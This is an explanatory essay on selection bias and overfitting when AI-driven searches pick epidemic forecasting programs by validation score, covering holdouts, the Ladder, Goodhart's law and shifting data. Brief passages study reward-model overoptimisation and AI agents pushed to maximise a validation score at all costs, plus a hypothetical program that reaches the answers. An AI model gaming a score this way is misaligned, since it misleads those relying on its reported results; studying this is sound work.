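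In the example where true accuracy varies and the noise is independent, the best of 2,000 programs scores 21.3 and has an expected true WIS of 27.5. The most accurate program has an expected true WIS of 25.6. The winner's score is therefore about 6 points too low, while the regret from choosing it is only about 2 points. The winner is also expected to be 1.5 points better than a program picked at random, so the selection was worthwhile. In the first example, the regret is zero because every program had a true WIS of 29.

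Choosing a winner and estimating its accuracy call for different methods. In their simulations, Berman and colleagues found that uncorrected scores were best for choosing a winner, because they use all the data to make the choice. To estimate the winner's accuracy when the candidates are similar, they recommend cross-fitting, which uses separate data for choosing and measuring. A team that only wants the best available program can reasonably pick the one with the lowest score, provided the programs are about equally noisy. A health agency that wants to know whether the program is good enough to use needs a separate estimate of its accuracy.

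Noise can also lead to a worse choice. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed this with two versions of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The simple version had one setting for all its input variables, and the flexible version had one for each. Giving every variable the same setting would make the flexible version identical to the simple one, so with ideal settings the flexible version would be at least as good.

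For each of 13 datasets, Cawley and Talbot chose the settings for a simple and a flexible version of a classifier by minimising an error estimated from the training data, then tested both versions on other data. On most of the datasets, the flexible version had a lower error during selection but a higher error in the test. On the heart data, for example, its selection error was 37.0 against 42.6 for the simple version, but it misclassified 22.8% of new cases against 16.7%. The flexible version was significantly better in the test on only one dataset.

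This is overfitting in model selection. Each classifier may fit its own parameters sensibly, but the search chooses settings that suit chance features of the data. Cawley and Talbot argue that low noise in the selection score matters at least as much as low bias. A score that is 5 points too low for every program still ranks them correctly, but a noisy score can rank them wrongly even if it is right on average.

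ERA can change almost anything about a program, which gives it much more freedom than a classifier with a handful of settings. But language models have learned from a large literature on forecasting, and most of their suggestions may be sensible enough that a wrong choice among them reduces accuracy only slightly. We can't tell from the experiments with classifiers which of these effects is larger for forecasts.

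### The probability of backtest overfitting

Investors have the same problem when they test thousands of trading rules on past prices, a practice known as backtesting. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proposes a way to measure how often selection fails, defined as the probability that the rule with the best past performance will rank below the median of all the candidate rules on other data.

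Their procedure needs only a record of how each candidate performed over time. For forecasting models, it would work as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each week and a column for each model, and enter the weekly WIS.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks of equal length.
3. Take half of the blocks, find the model with the lowest average WIS on them, and record its rank on the other half.
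4. Repeat this for every possible way of choosing half of the blocks.
5. Calculate the share of these splits in which the winner ranked below the median on the other half.

With 16 blocks there are 12,870 splits. (Bailey and colleagues print 12,780, apparently a slip.) For each split, they also convert the winner's rank *r* among *N* models, where the best model has rank *N*, into a logit. The relative rank is ω = *r*/(*N* + 1), and the logit is ln(ω/(1 − ω)). The logit is negative when the winner falls below the median, so the probability of overfitting is the share of splits with a negative logit.

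Here is a small invented case with four models and four blocks. The numbers are average WIS.

| Model | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Q | 27 | 27 | 28 | 27 |
| R | 33 | 33 | 24 | 26 |
| S | 31 | 30 | 31 | 30 |

There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Winner's place on the other two blocks |
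|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | P | 4th |
| 3 and 4 | R | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | P | 2nd |
| 2 and 4 | Q | 2nd |
| 1 and 4 | Q | 1st |
| 2 and 3 | Q | 1st |

The winner falls below the median in two of six splits, so the estimated probability of overfitting is 33%. Bailey and colleagues mention 5% as a customary limit. Both failures occur when the blocks used to choose the winner are adjacent, as ERA's validation windows are.

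In one demonstration, Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on a series of random prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 1.27. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best version had a ratio of 1.54. The estimated probability of overfitting was 55% for the random prices and 13% for the prices with the pattern, although both ratios look attractive.

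They also simulated 100 strategies over 1,000 days, where one strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1 and the rest had a ratio of zero. The probability of overfitting was between 70% and 80%. Doubling the number of strategies raised it to between 75% and 85%, while doubling the number of days lowered it to between 40% and 50%. These percentages are probably too high, because Bailey and colleagues adjusted each simulated series to have exactly the intended ratio over the whole period. A strategy that did better than intended in one half therefore had to do worse in the other. If luck in the two halves were independent, choosing among equally good strategies would give a probability of about 50%.

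For the same reason, a high probability does not show that the winner is bad. Bailey and colleagues point out that it can occur when all the candidates are skilful, and almost equally so. They also warn against using the probability to guide a search, and quote Strathern's version of Goodhart's law to explain why.

The procedure would be awkward to apply to ERA. For guided searches, Bailey and colleagues allow only the final result of each search as a column. A tree of 2,000 programs would therefore provide one column, and the 50 COVID-19 strategies would provide 50. But each search has already used all the weeks in its window, so neither half would be a fresh test, and the estimate would probably be too low. Scores from after the window would avoid this problem, but for the 50 strategies they cover only three forecast dates, too few to divide into useful blocks.

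### What can a fresh test correct?

The simplest way to remove selection bias is to score the winner on a fresh holdout of weeks that played no part in the choice. The winner's luck in the validation window does not carry over to those weeks, so on average its new score equals its true WIS for weeks of that kind. Bailey and colleagues object that a holdout ignores how many candidates the researcher tried. Their objection holds if she keeps reusing the same holdout. If she uses it once, after fixing her choice, the score is unbiased whether the winner beat ten programs or 10,000.

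Their other objections are harder to answer. Researchers often know how a past period turned out, and this can influence their designs even if they never open the holdout data. A language model trained on text written after that period could have the same advantage. Holdouts also set aside recent data that would be valuable for choosing a model. They require a lot of data, too. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using holdouts with fewer than 1,000 observations, about 20 years of weekly data.

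A short holdout gives an unbiased estimate that may still be far from the truth. If a six-week average has a standard error of 2 and the weeks are independent, a three-week average has a standard error of 2.8. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions of an instruction on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points.

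Nested validation makes better use of limited data. An inner step chooses a model, an outer step tests it on data the inner step did not use, and the researcher repeats both steps on different splits. The researcher has to choose afresh for each split. When Cawley and Talbot instead chose a classifier's settings once, using all the data, and only then divided the data for testing, the estimated error was too low on all 13 datasets. On the breast cancer data, it was 26.3%, against 27.5% with nested validation. In another experiment, a different shortcut made one of three roughly equal classifiers appear significantly better than the others.

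ERA's season-long study ran a new search in each of its 14 rounds, so it resembles nested validation adapted to data that arrive in order. This design is much stronger than reporting the winning validation scores, but every round required a complete search.

The result describes the search procedure rather than any single winner. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on approving updates to clinical models, makes this point about nested cross-validation, which estimates how well a method of selecting models performs, not how well the deployed model does. If an agency ran a fifteenth search and used its winner, the first 14 rounds would indicate how well such winners usually perform, but the new program could still perform badly.

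Neither a holdout nor nested validation can detect an error that affects every split. If the hospital counts in both the validation window and the holdout include later corrections, both scores will be too good. These tests also don't make the original choice less noisy. To reduce this noise, Cawley and Talbot suggest using more validation data, tuning fewer settings, stopping the search early, or averaging several models instead of relying on a single winner.

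## Does searching harder make the problem worse?

The calculations so far assume that all 2,000 programs were written before any were scored. But ERA mostly rewrites programs that scored well, so every program after the first depends partly on how earlier ones scored on the same six forecast dates. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the data, and it can inflate a score far more than picking the best program from a fixed list does.

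### How small pieces of luck add up

Suppose each rewrite makes one small change that doesn't affect a program's true accuracy but moves its validation score up or down by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If a search tries 20 such changes separately on the original program and keeps the best version, it will look about 0.6 points better than the original. If the search instead keeps every change that lowers (improves) the score and builds the next change on top of it, and the effects simply add, the final program will look about 2.4 points better. The gains can't continue at this rate for long, because changes interfere with one another and six weeks of data contain a limited number of chance patterns to fit.

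Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the effect can be when the data contain no real pattern. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random yes-or-no label, and split them equally between a training set and a holdout. Their imaginary analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and wasn't negligible in either, then predicted each label by a vote of 500 of these variables. The vote was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout, although no such vote can be right more than half the time on fresh data.

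The vote did much better than any single variable because it combined 500 small coincidences that the analyst had used the holdout to find. A typical variable, used alone, would have classified about 50.6% of the holdout correctly. Even the best of 10,000 classifiers that guess at random would get only about 52% right.

To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues propose a "reusable holdout", which the analyst can consult only through an algorithm. If a classifier's scores on the training set and the holdout are close, the algorithm reports only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. It stops returning results once the analyst has overfit a set number of times. In the experiment with random labels, this method kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables informative,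 the analyst could still find a good classifier.

### The Ladder

Organisers of machine-learning competitions have a similar problem. On Kaggle, a platform that hosts them, teams submit predictions for cases whose answers are hidden and see their score on a public leaderboard. Teams can keep adjusting their predictions to raise that score, but the final ranking uses other hidden cases.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a team with no skill could exploit this. The team submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that got more than half right, and then submits their majority vote. The table gives approximate error rates on a public leaderboard with 4,000 cases. The true error rate is 50% throughout.

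| Random submissions | Lowest error among them | Error of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| 500 | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| 2,000 | 47.3% | 34.5% |

ERA doesn't attack its own score in this way. Its hybrid models come closest, because each combined two models that had won earlier searches that used the same six dates.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to release less information. Before the competition, the host chooses a step size η. For each submission, it then does the following:

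1. Calculate the submission's error on the hidden cases.
2. If the error is lower than the best published score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Suppose a forecasting search received its WIS through a Ladder with a step of 1 point.

| Program | Actual WIS | WIS needed for a new score | Published score |
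|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31.4 | any | 31 |
| B | 30.6 | below 30 | 31 |
| C | 29.7 | below 30 | 30 |
| D | 29.2 | below 29 | 30 |
| E | 28.8 | below 29 | 29 |

Program B scored 0.8 points better than A, but the search receives a score of 31 for both, so it can't build on a difference that may well be luck. ERA's ranking, by contrast, counts even the smallest difference.

The Ladder works because it can report only a few improvements. If errors lie between 0 and 1 and the step is 0.05, it can report at most about 20, however many submissions arrive. Blum and Hardt prove that with *k* submissions and *n* independent cases, the error of the leading score is at most of the order of (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can raise that error to the order of √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with *k*.

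Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It compares the new submission with the current best on each case and uses the standard error of the average difference as the step. They tried this version on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, and the rankings came out almost the same as Kaggle's. That contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder doesn't distort a leaderboard that is already reliable. The evidence that it resists overfitting comes from their simulated attack, where it kept the bias small.

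To use the automatic step for forecasts, the host would have to compare programs date by date. Suppose a new program beats the leader by an average of 0.4 points over six dates, and the six differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The step is then 0.8/√6, or 0.33, so the new program just passes. If the host instead treated all 1,248 forecasts as independent, the step would probably be far too small, and the Ladder would accept many programs that were merely lucky. Even 0.33 is probably too small, because forecasts from neighbouring dates cover some of the same weeks.

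### When the error has the heavier tail

The work on holdouts is about whether a score is accurate, while another line of theory is about whether very strong selection on a proxy still improves the goal. This theory again treats the proxy as the goal plus an error, *M* = *V* + *X*, and in this literature higher values are better. For a forecasting program, the true value *V* would be its accuracy and the error *X* its luck in the validation window.

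The answer depends on how often *V* and the error *X* take extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when *V* and *X* are independent, the expected *V* keeps rising as selection becomes stricter if *X* has a sufficiently light tail and *V* has no upper limit. They also prove that, in the same independent case, if *X* is heavy-tailed and *V* has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected *V* eventually falls back to the average of all candidates, which is no better than picking at random.

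In the previous section's example with normal distributions, about a fifth of a program's lead was likely to be real however large the lead, so better scores still meant better programs. When the error *X* is heavy-tailed, an extremely good score is more likely to come from one extreme value of *X* than from a fairly large error combined with fairly high true quality, so it is mostly evidence of an extreme error.

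*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, studies a goal that has an upper limit. In their model, the true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so random candidates have an average value of 0.5. The table applies the model to two kinds of error with the same standard deviation, about 0.15. Extreme values are rare for the exponential error and much more common for the other, which follows a power law with a density proportional to *x*^−3.5.

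| Share of candidates selected | Average true value, exponential error | Average true value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 in 15 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Best 1 in 210 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Best 1 in 730 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Best 1 in 13,300 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

With the exponential error, stricter selection stops helping but does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. With the power-law error, selecting one candidate in 15 works very well, but selecting one in 13,300 is hardly better than choosing at random. They call this a strong Goodhart's law because further optimisation makes the outcome worse.

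All of these results assume that error and true value are independent, which is doubtful for forecasts. Forecaster B's narrow intervals made her scores lucky in quiet weeks and also made her the worse forecaster in the long run. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for such a connection. For normal distributions, the share of a very good score's lead that is real is approximately

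$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c},$$

where *a* is the variance of true value, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = 0, this gives the one fifth from the previous section. If the less accurate programs tend to be the luckier ones, *c* is negative. At *c* = −1.5 the share becomes −0.25, so each point of improvement in the score goes with a quarter of a point of lost accuracy.

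Majka and El-Mhamdi restrict their result to cases where true value varies more than the error, which makes the share always positive. A search with plenty of validation data and very different candidates probably meets this condition, but one with six weeks of data and many similar candidates may not. In that case, a quiet window could favour worse programs even without heavy tails.

### A floor under the forecast error

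None of this theory is about epidemics, so applying it to forecasts is an inference. Even a perfect model couldn't predict next week's admissions exactly, because chance affects who meets whom and who becomes seriously ill. The true WIS therefore has a minimum above zero. A validation score can fall below that minimum, because a program can fit chance events in the validation weeks.

Suppose the floor is 25 and a search starts with a crude program that scores 40. Early rewrites can fix real mistakes, such as ignoring the latest trend, and these improvements should carry over to other weeks. As the best programs approach 25, less real improvement is possible, but there are still as many coincidences to fit. If the validation score reaches 24, at least 1 point of the total gain is luck. Since nobody knows where the floor is, the search can pass it unnoticed. Later gains are likely to contain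 a growing share of noise, although that alone doesn't make the programs worse.

Ordinary luck seems less likely to cause a collapse like the one in the power-law column. The WIS can't fall below zero, which limits how much luck can improve a program's score, and the most extreme weekly scores are bad ones that follow a sudden jump in admissions. A flaw in the scoring could cause one, however. A program that gained access to the answers could score close to zero, and a thorough search would select it over every program without that access, even if it appeared only once in 2,000 attempts.

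*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) gives some idea of what late gains consist of in searches where a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. On mathematical problems, tuning only the numerical settings of one program from the middle of a search often matched or beat the final result. Those gains were real, because the score on a mathematical problem is exact. In a forecasting search, late rewrites that mostly adjust numerical settings could easily be fitting noise, and detecting this would require scoring the models on other weeks.

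### Kaggle's reassuring record

Adaptive reuse can do less harm than it did in the experiment with random labels. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues of more than 100 Kaggle competitions. The study compared the public rankings, which teams could see throughout, with the final rankings on separate data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Another 2019 study, by Recht and colleagues, built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old test sets mostly did better on the new ones too.

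One explanation, from Mania and colleagues in the same year, is that competing models make very similar predictions. As with ERA's related programs, this leaves less luck to exploit. Another, from Blum and Hardt, is that people may use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, in effect following the Ladder's rule voluntarily.

Language models trained on human feedback are the best-known example of the opposite outcome. Developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the language model to get high predicted ratings. In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied what happens as this training continues. According to Kwa and colleagues' summary, the language model's true performance begins to fall once it has moved too far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues named this overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues'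 own tests suggest that the reward models they examined have light-tailed errors, but they doubt that the errors are independent of true quality. If they are right about both, performance can decline even without heavy tails.

A reward model is a learned approximation that can be badly wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. The WIS is a fixed formula, so a forecasting search can't exploit that kind of error. Kaggle competitions are a closer comparison because they also choose programs by their error on hidden answers, though they use far more hidden cases than a six-week test provides.

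### AI agents on MLE-bench

The benchmark MLE-bench tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) gave agents 24 hours and one powerful processor for each of 22 contests. The agents wrote programs, improved them using a validation score, and submitted the program that scored best. Its score on a separate test set determined whether it would have won a medal in the original contest.

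An agent called AIDE, which always builds on its current best program, kept improving its validation score through the day, but its medal rate on the test data levelled off and declined slightly. To measure how much relying on validation scores hurt performance, Toledo and colleagues repeated the searches using test scores instead.

| Search method | Rise in medal rate when the test score guided everything |
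|---|---|
| Tree search | 9.4 percentage points |
| Evolutionary search | 12.4 percentage points |
| Greedy search, improved prompts | 15.0 percentage points |
| Greedy search, AIDE | 16.6 percentage points |

Next, they let the validation score guide the search as usual and used the test score only to choose the final program. This alone raised medal rates by 9 to 11.6 points. It closed the whole gap for tree search and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of it for greedy search. Guided by the validation score, the agents had often found a better program than the one they submitted, but they couldn't reliably use that score to pick out the best one.

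These figures probably exaggerate the loss, because the winner's curse also affects a program chosen for its test score. Submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting only the best test result added about 10 points, a gain that is probably exaggerated for the same reason. A health agency has to act before it knows which of three forecasts was right. It could average them, but that would bring a different benefit, which Toledo and colleagues did not measure.

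*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, found that searching for longer helped once the scoring was reliable. The researchers ran searches for 72 hours on 30 contests and recorded the agents' percentile rank among the human competitors. When agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, their average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When an outside program scored every candidate on the same hidden cases, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

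The outside program kept one set of hidden cases for the search and another for the final choice. Using the search set for the final choice too made hardly any difference, which would be surprising if the agents had overfitted to it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy scoring rather than from programs memorising their validation data. Some agents had benefited from lucky splits of the data. In other cases, a bug in the scoring code gave a perfect score whatever the data were, and later rewrites started from a worthless program. Such a bug is an example of a heavy-tailed error because it is rare but outscores every valid result.

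The comparison is encouraging for ERA, which already scores every COVID-19 program with the same code on the same dates. However, fixing the data only prevents some candidates from being scored on easier data than others. If six particular weeks happen to suit a certain kind of program, that kind will have an advantage throughout the search.

### How much carries over to six weeks of data?

Bertran and colleagues also ran experiments with Claude-based agents on eight datasets and found even less overfitting. The agents' validation and holdout scores stayed close together for up to several hundred rounds. In a second version, a one-bit form of the Ladder, the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. They did as well as the agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, the gap between validation and holdout accuracy never exceeded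 1.9 percentage points.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to provoke overfitting by giving agents the validation data and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. To detect this, they gave a new agent the training data and a short description of the model, but no validation data. The new agent fell short of the validation score in every one of the 38 cases, and in only 6 of the other 64. A forecasting team could try the same test, since a short description should be enough to reproduce the score of a model based on a good idea, but not of one that fits coincidences in the validation data.

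The datasets in these experiments had at least 5,000 validation cases, drawn at random from the same source as the holdout. With 5,000 cases, Bertran and colleagues' mathematical guarantee puts the measured accuracy of the seventh improvement within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. The previous section roughly equated six weeks of forecasts, at a correlation of 0.1, with 10 independent cases. For 10 cases, the same formula gives a margin of 105 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because accuracy can only range from 0 to 100%. Actual errors are usually much smaller than these worst-case limits, but the reassuring results from large datasets don't necessarily apply to an epidemic. Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 questions are closer in size, and their final scores were badly inflated even though the questions were separate problems.

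The starting point of a search may also matter. In *From Failing to Passing* (2026), a language model evolved rules for rewriting programming tasks so that another model could solve them more often. When the search started without any rules, it improved accuracy on the training tasks but not on the test tasks. Starting with rules had apparently steered the search towards changes that worked more widely. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) found that complicated evolved programs could still work well on new data, and conjectured that the language model's prior knowledge kept the search away from meaningless patterns. ERA would get the same protection when Gemini suggests methods that epidemiologists have used for years. Prior knowledge would help less with choosing numerical settings, such as how far to shrink a prediction towards zero, because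 the literature seldom favours one value over another.

Overfitting in a forecasting search will also be hard to measure from a later score. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, subtracts the improvement on test data from the improvement on validation data and treats a positive gap as overfitting. This is reasonable when cases are randomly assigned to the two sets. But a forecasting search always validates on earlier weeks and is tested on later ones, so a program can also do worse on the test because the epidemic has changed.

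## When is past data a poor guide to the next wave?

A search can choose the wrong program even when luck plays no part. In the first section, Forecaster A predicted a wide range (80 to 130) and Forecaster B predicted a narrow one (95 to 105). Suppose hospitals admit exactly 102 people in each of six weeks. B has the lower average WIS, so the search keeps B. Admissions then jump to 150 in two of the next six weeks.

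| Forecaster | Average WIS, six calm weeks | Average WIS, next six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| B | 1.33 | 16.7 |

The calm weeks contain no noise. Ten years of them would produce the same two averages and make B look like an even safer choice. If *p* is the share of weeks with a surge, B's average lead over A is

$$2.67 - 16.67\,p$$

points, which is positive only while *p* is below the 16% found earlier. The validation window shows what *p* was in the past, but the right choice depends on what it will be. A holdout from the same calm period wouldn't help, and neither would shrinking the scores, because both assume that future weeks will resemble past ones. The harm from selecting B is the 2.9 points by which it now trails A.

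### What changes between waves

A new variant may spread faster, or infect people whom vaccines or earlier infections had protected. Immunity builds up during a wave and later wanes, so the same number of infections can be followed by growth in November and decline in February. People also change how much they mix with others.

Admission counts can change even when the amount of disease doesn't. The hubs predict admissions with a confirmed infection, so the count falls if hospitals test fewer patients on arrival and rises if a new rule requires more hospitals to report. A program that has learned to treat every rise as the start of a wave would mistake the extra reporting for one.

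In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a language model through a series of COVID-19 variants. They trained it on data up to the end of May 2021 and then left it unchanged. Each week until December 2022, it predicted the trend in hospitalisations in every US state, using five categories from a substantial fall to a substantial rise. They also tested EpiEvolve, which gives the same model notes on its recent mistakes.

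| Main variant | Fixed model correct | EpiEvolve correct |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 58.7% | 62.4% |
| Omicron BA.1 | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Omicron BA.2 | 64.2% | 68.7% |
| Omicron BA.5 | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| Omicron BQ.1 | 45.6% | 58.2% |

The fixed model did better when the first Omicron variant arrived, so a new variant doesn't always make old experience less useful. Its accuracy then fell sharply with BA.5. Harder-to-predict weeks may explain some of that fall, but EpiEvolve lost much less accuracy in the same weeks, which suggests the fixed model's experience was also out of date.

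Retraining the model on each week's new results raised average accuracy only from 56.1% to 56.6%. The model still took five weeks to recover after a change of variant, while EpiEvolve took two. When EpiEvolve searches for similar past cases, it halves the similarity score of any case from before the latest change, so old cases count for less but remain available.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google's developers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With about 43,000 terms for every data point, many would have matched by luck.

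Other search terms tracked flu only because both were seasonal. The developers of Google Flu Trends found that searches about high school basketball rose and fell with flu, and removed them by hand. Basketball is a winter sport in American schools, so the match would have held up when tested on other ordinary winters. In 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic outside the usual season, and Google Flu Trends missed it completely.

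Google updated the model that year, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that they were more than double CDC's figures. Lazer and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a simple projection from CDC's figures, which were published about two weeks late. The average error was 0.49 percentage points for Google Flu Trends and 0.31 for the projection. A model that combined the two had an error of 0.23, so the searches still contained useful information.

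Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause of the errors than alarming news coverage, which many people blamed, because the overestimates lasted for more than two years. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. The evidence is circumstantial, since Google never published the 45 terms it used. But regular recalibration against the CDC's figures would have removed much of the error whatever its cause.

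### Ensembles that favour recent winners

Forecast hubs have to decide how much to trust past scores when they combine models. They can treat all models equally or give more weight to those that have done well lately. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested both approaches. In their weighted ensembles, model *m* receives the weight

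$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}},$$

where $r_m$ is the model's recent WIS relative to a simple baseline, and θ controls how strongly the ensemble favours low scores. If θ is zero, all the weights are equal. If θ is 5, two models with relative scores of 0.6 and 0.9 receive weights of 82% and 18%. A search that keeps only its best program is like an ensemble with an infinitely large θ.

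Ray and colleagues tried many versions of their ensembles on US data up to April 2021. They then stopped changing their methods and tested them on forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The weighted ensembles used the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks. The table shows which approach had the lower average WIS when the ensemble took a median of the models' forecasts.

| Test | Cases | Deaths |
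|---|---|---|
| United States, development | Weighted | Weighted |
| United States, later test | Unweighted | Weighted |
| Europe, later test | Unweighted | Unweighted |

Weighting helped with US deaths because a few models were consistently good. The weighted ensemble beat the unweighted one in nearly every week. Deaths are also easier to predict than cases because people usually test positive some time before they die, so models can use a rise in cases to predict a rise in deaths. Cases have no comparably reliable early signal.

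The best model for forecasting cases kept changing. In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and within weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened to another model during the Omicron wave in January 2022. Ray and colleagues write that the ensemble gave both models more weight "just as their performance dropped". Such a delay is hard to avoid, because nobody can score a four-week forecast until four weeks have passed.

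The European result is weaker evidence against weighting. About half of the models covered only a few countries, so an ensemble limited to the top ten had very few forecasts to combine in many places.

A limit on each model's weight might have prevented much of the damage. When Ray and colleagues reran the US case forecasts with each model's weight capped at 20% or 30%, the average WIS improved considerably, mostly near the peaks of waves. They warn that they tried the caps after seeing the results. The US hub nevertheless adopted a 30% limit for its weighted death forecasts in January 2022.

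### Choosing a model on its last four weeks

EpiGuard (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a disease-warning system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, relies even more on recent performance. It selects from a pool of more than 30 forecasting models, from simple averages to large neural networks. For a four-week forecast, EpiGuard holds back the latest four weekly values and runs every model on the earlier ones. It then forecasts the next four weeks with the model that had the lowest mean squared error on the held-back values.

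This rule can fail at the peak of a wave. Suppose admissions have been rising by 50 a week and are about to start falling by 50 a week. One model continues the latest trend, and the other repeats the latest count.

| | Four weeks used to choose | Next four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Actual admissions | 200, 250, 300, 350 | 300, 250, 200, 150 |
| Trend model | 200, 250, 300, 350 | 400, 450, 500, 550 |
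| No-change model | 150, 150, 150, 150 | 350, 350, 350, 350 |

The trend model has an error of zero in the first four weeks, so the rule picks it. Its mean squared error in the next four weeks is 75,000, four times that of the no-change model. The forecast date in this example is at the peak, the worst moment for the trend model. The trend model would have been the right choice earlier in the rise.

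Wei and colleagues tested EpiGuard on five Chinese series of test positivity for respiratory infections and ten US series of disease counts. On average, it beat the best rival system by 9.7% on the Chinese data and 14.0% on the US data. They also tried using one model from the pool throughout. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error, a model's error divided by that of a simple reference forecast, so lower is better.

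| Method | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| EpiGuard's choice each time | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| Always Toto 2.0 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| Always Moirai 2.0 | 1.62 | 0.92 |
| Always Sundial | 1.71 | 1.06 |

Wei and colleagues argue that the pool is worthwhile because different models came first in the two countries. Choosing by recent error protected EpiGuard from the weaker models. But using Toto 2.0 everywhere would have worked about as well, and Moirai 2.0 had a slightly lower error than EpiGuard on the US data by a second measure. These averages combine calm weeks with turning points, so they don't show how the rule performs at a peak.

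### Counts that change after the forecast

Even a well-chosen past period can mislead a search if its counts were later revised. The newest counts tend to be the least complete, because some hospitals report late. For example, the first report of a week might contain 80% of its admissions, the second 95%, and the third all of them.

| Week | Count on the forecast date | Final count |
|---|---|---|
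| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 114 | 120 |
| 3 | 112 | 140 |

A program predicts the next week's count by adding the latest weekly change to the latest count. With the final counts, it predicts 160 for week 4, which is correct if the growth continues. With the counts a forecaster would have had at the time, it predicts a decline to 110, even though the final counts rise steadily.

A retrospective test can avoid this by using the version of the data that was available on each forecast date. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database that makes this possible by storing, with each value, the date the events happened and the date the value was issued. The final counts are still the right ones to score against. Ray and colleagues calculated their weights from the data available each week, but judged the resulting forecasts against later, corrected figures.

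McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, compared the accuracy of models using final data with their accuracy using only the data available when each forecast was made. They forecast COVID-19 case rates in 306 US hospital regions during the second half of 2020, using simple models based on past cases and one extra indicator, such as insurance claims. The models appeared up to 10% more accurate with the final data.

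Using final data also changed the ranking of the indicators. One indicator based on insurance claims was among the best on final data, but with the data available at the time of each forecast, it added almost nothing to a model that used only past cases. Another claims indicator, with smaller revisions, remained useful. The change in ranking matters more for a search than a general overstatement of accuracy does, because a search on final data could choose an indicator that is of no use when the forecast is made.

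*Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness* (Kandula, Yamana and colleagues, 2018) found that, for influenza in 2016-17, final data improved the overall scores of three forecasting methods by 3% to 8%. One-week-ahead scores improved by 22%, though some forecasts for later weeks became slightly worse. Bracher and Funk found a similar pattern in ERA's retrospective test. ERA's WIS was 31% lower than the ensemble's where the latest count later changed by more than a quarter, and the same where the count changed by 1% or less.

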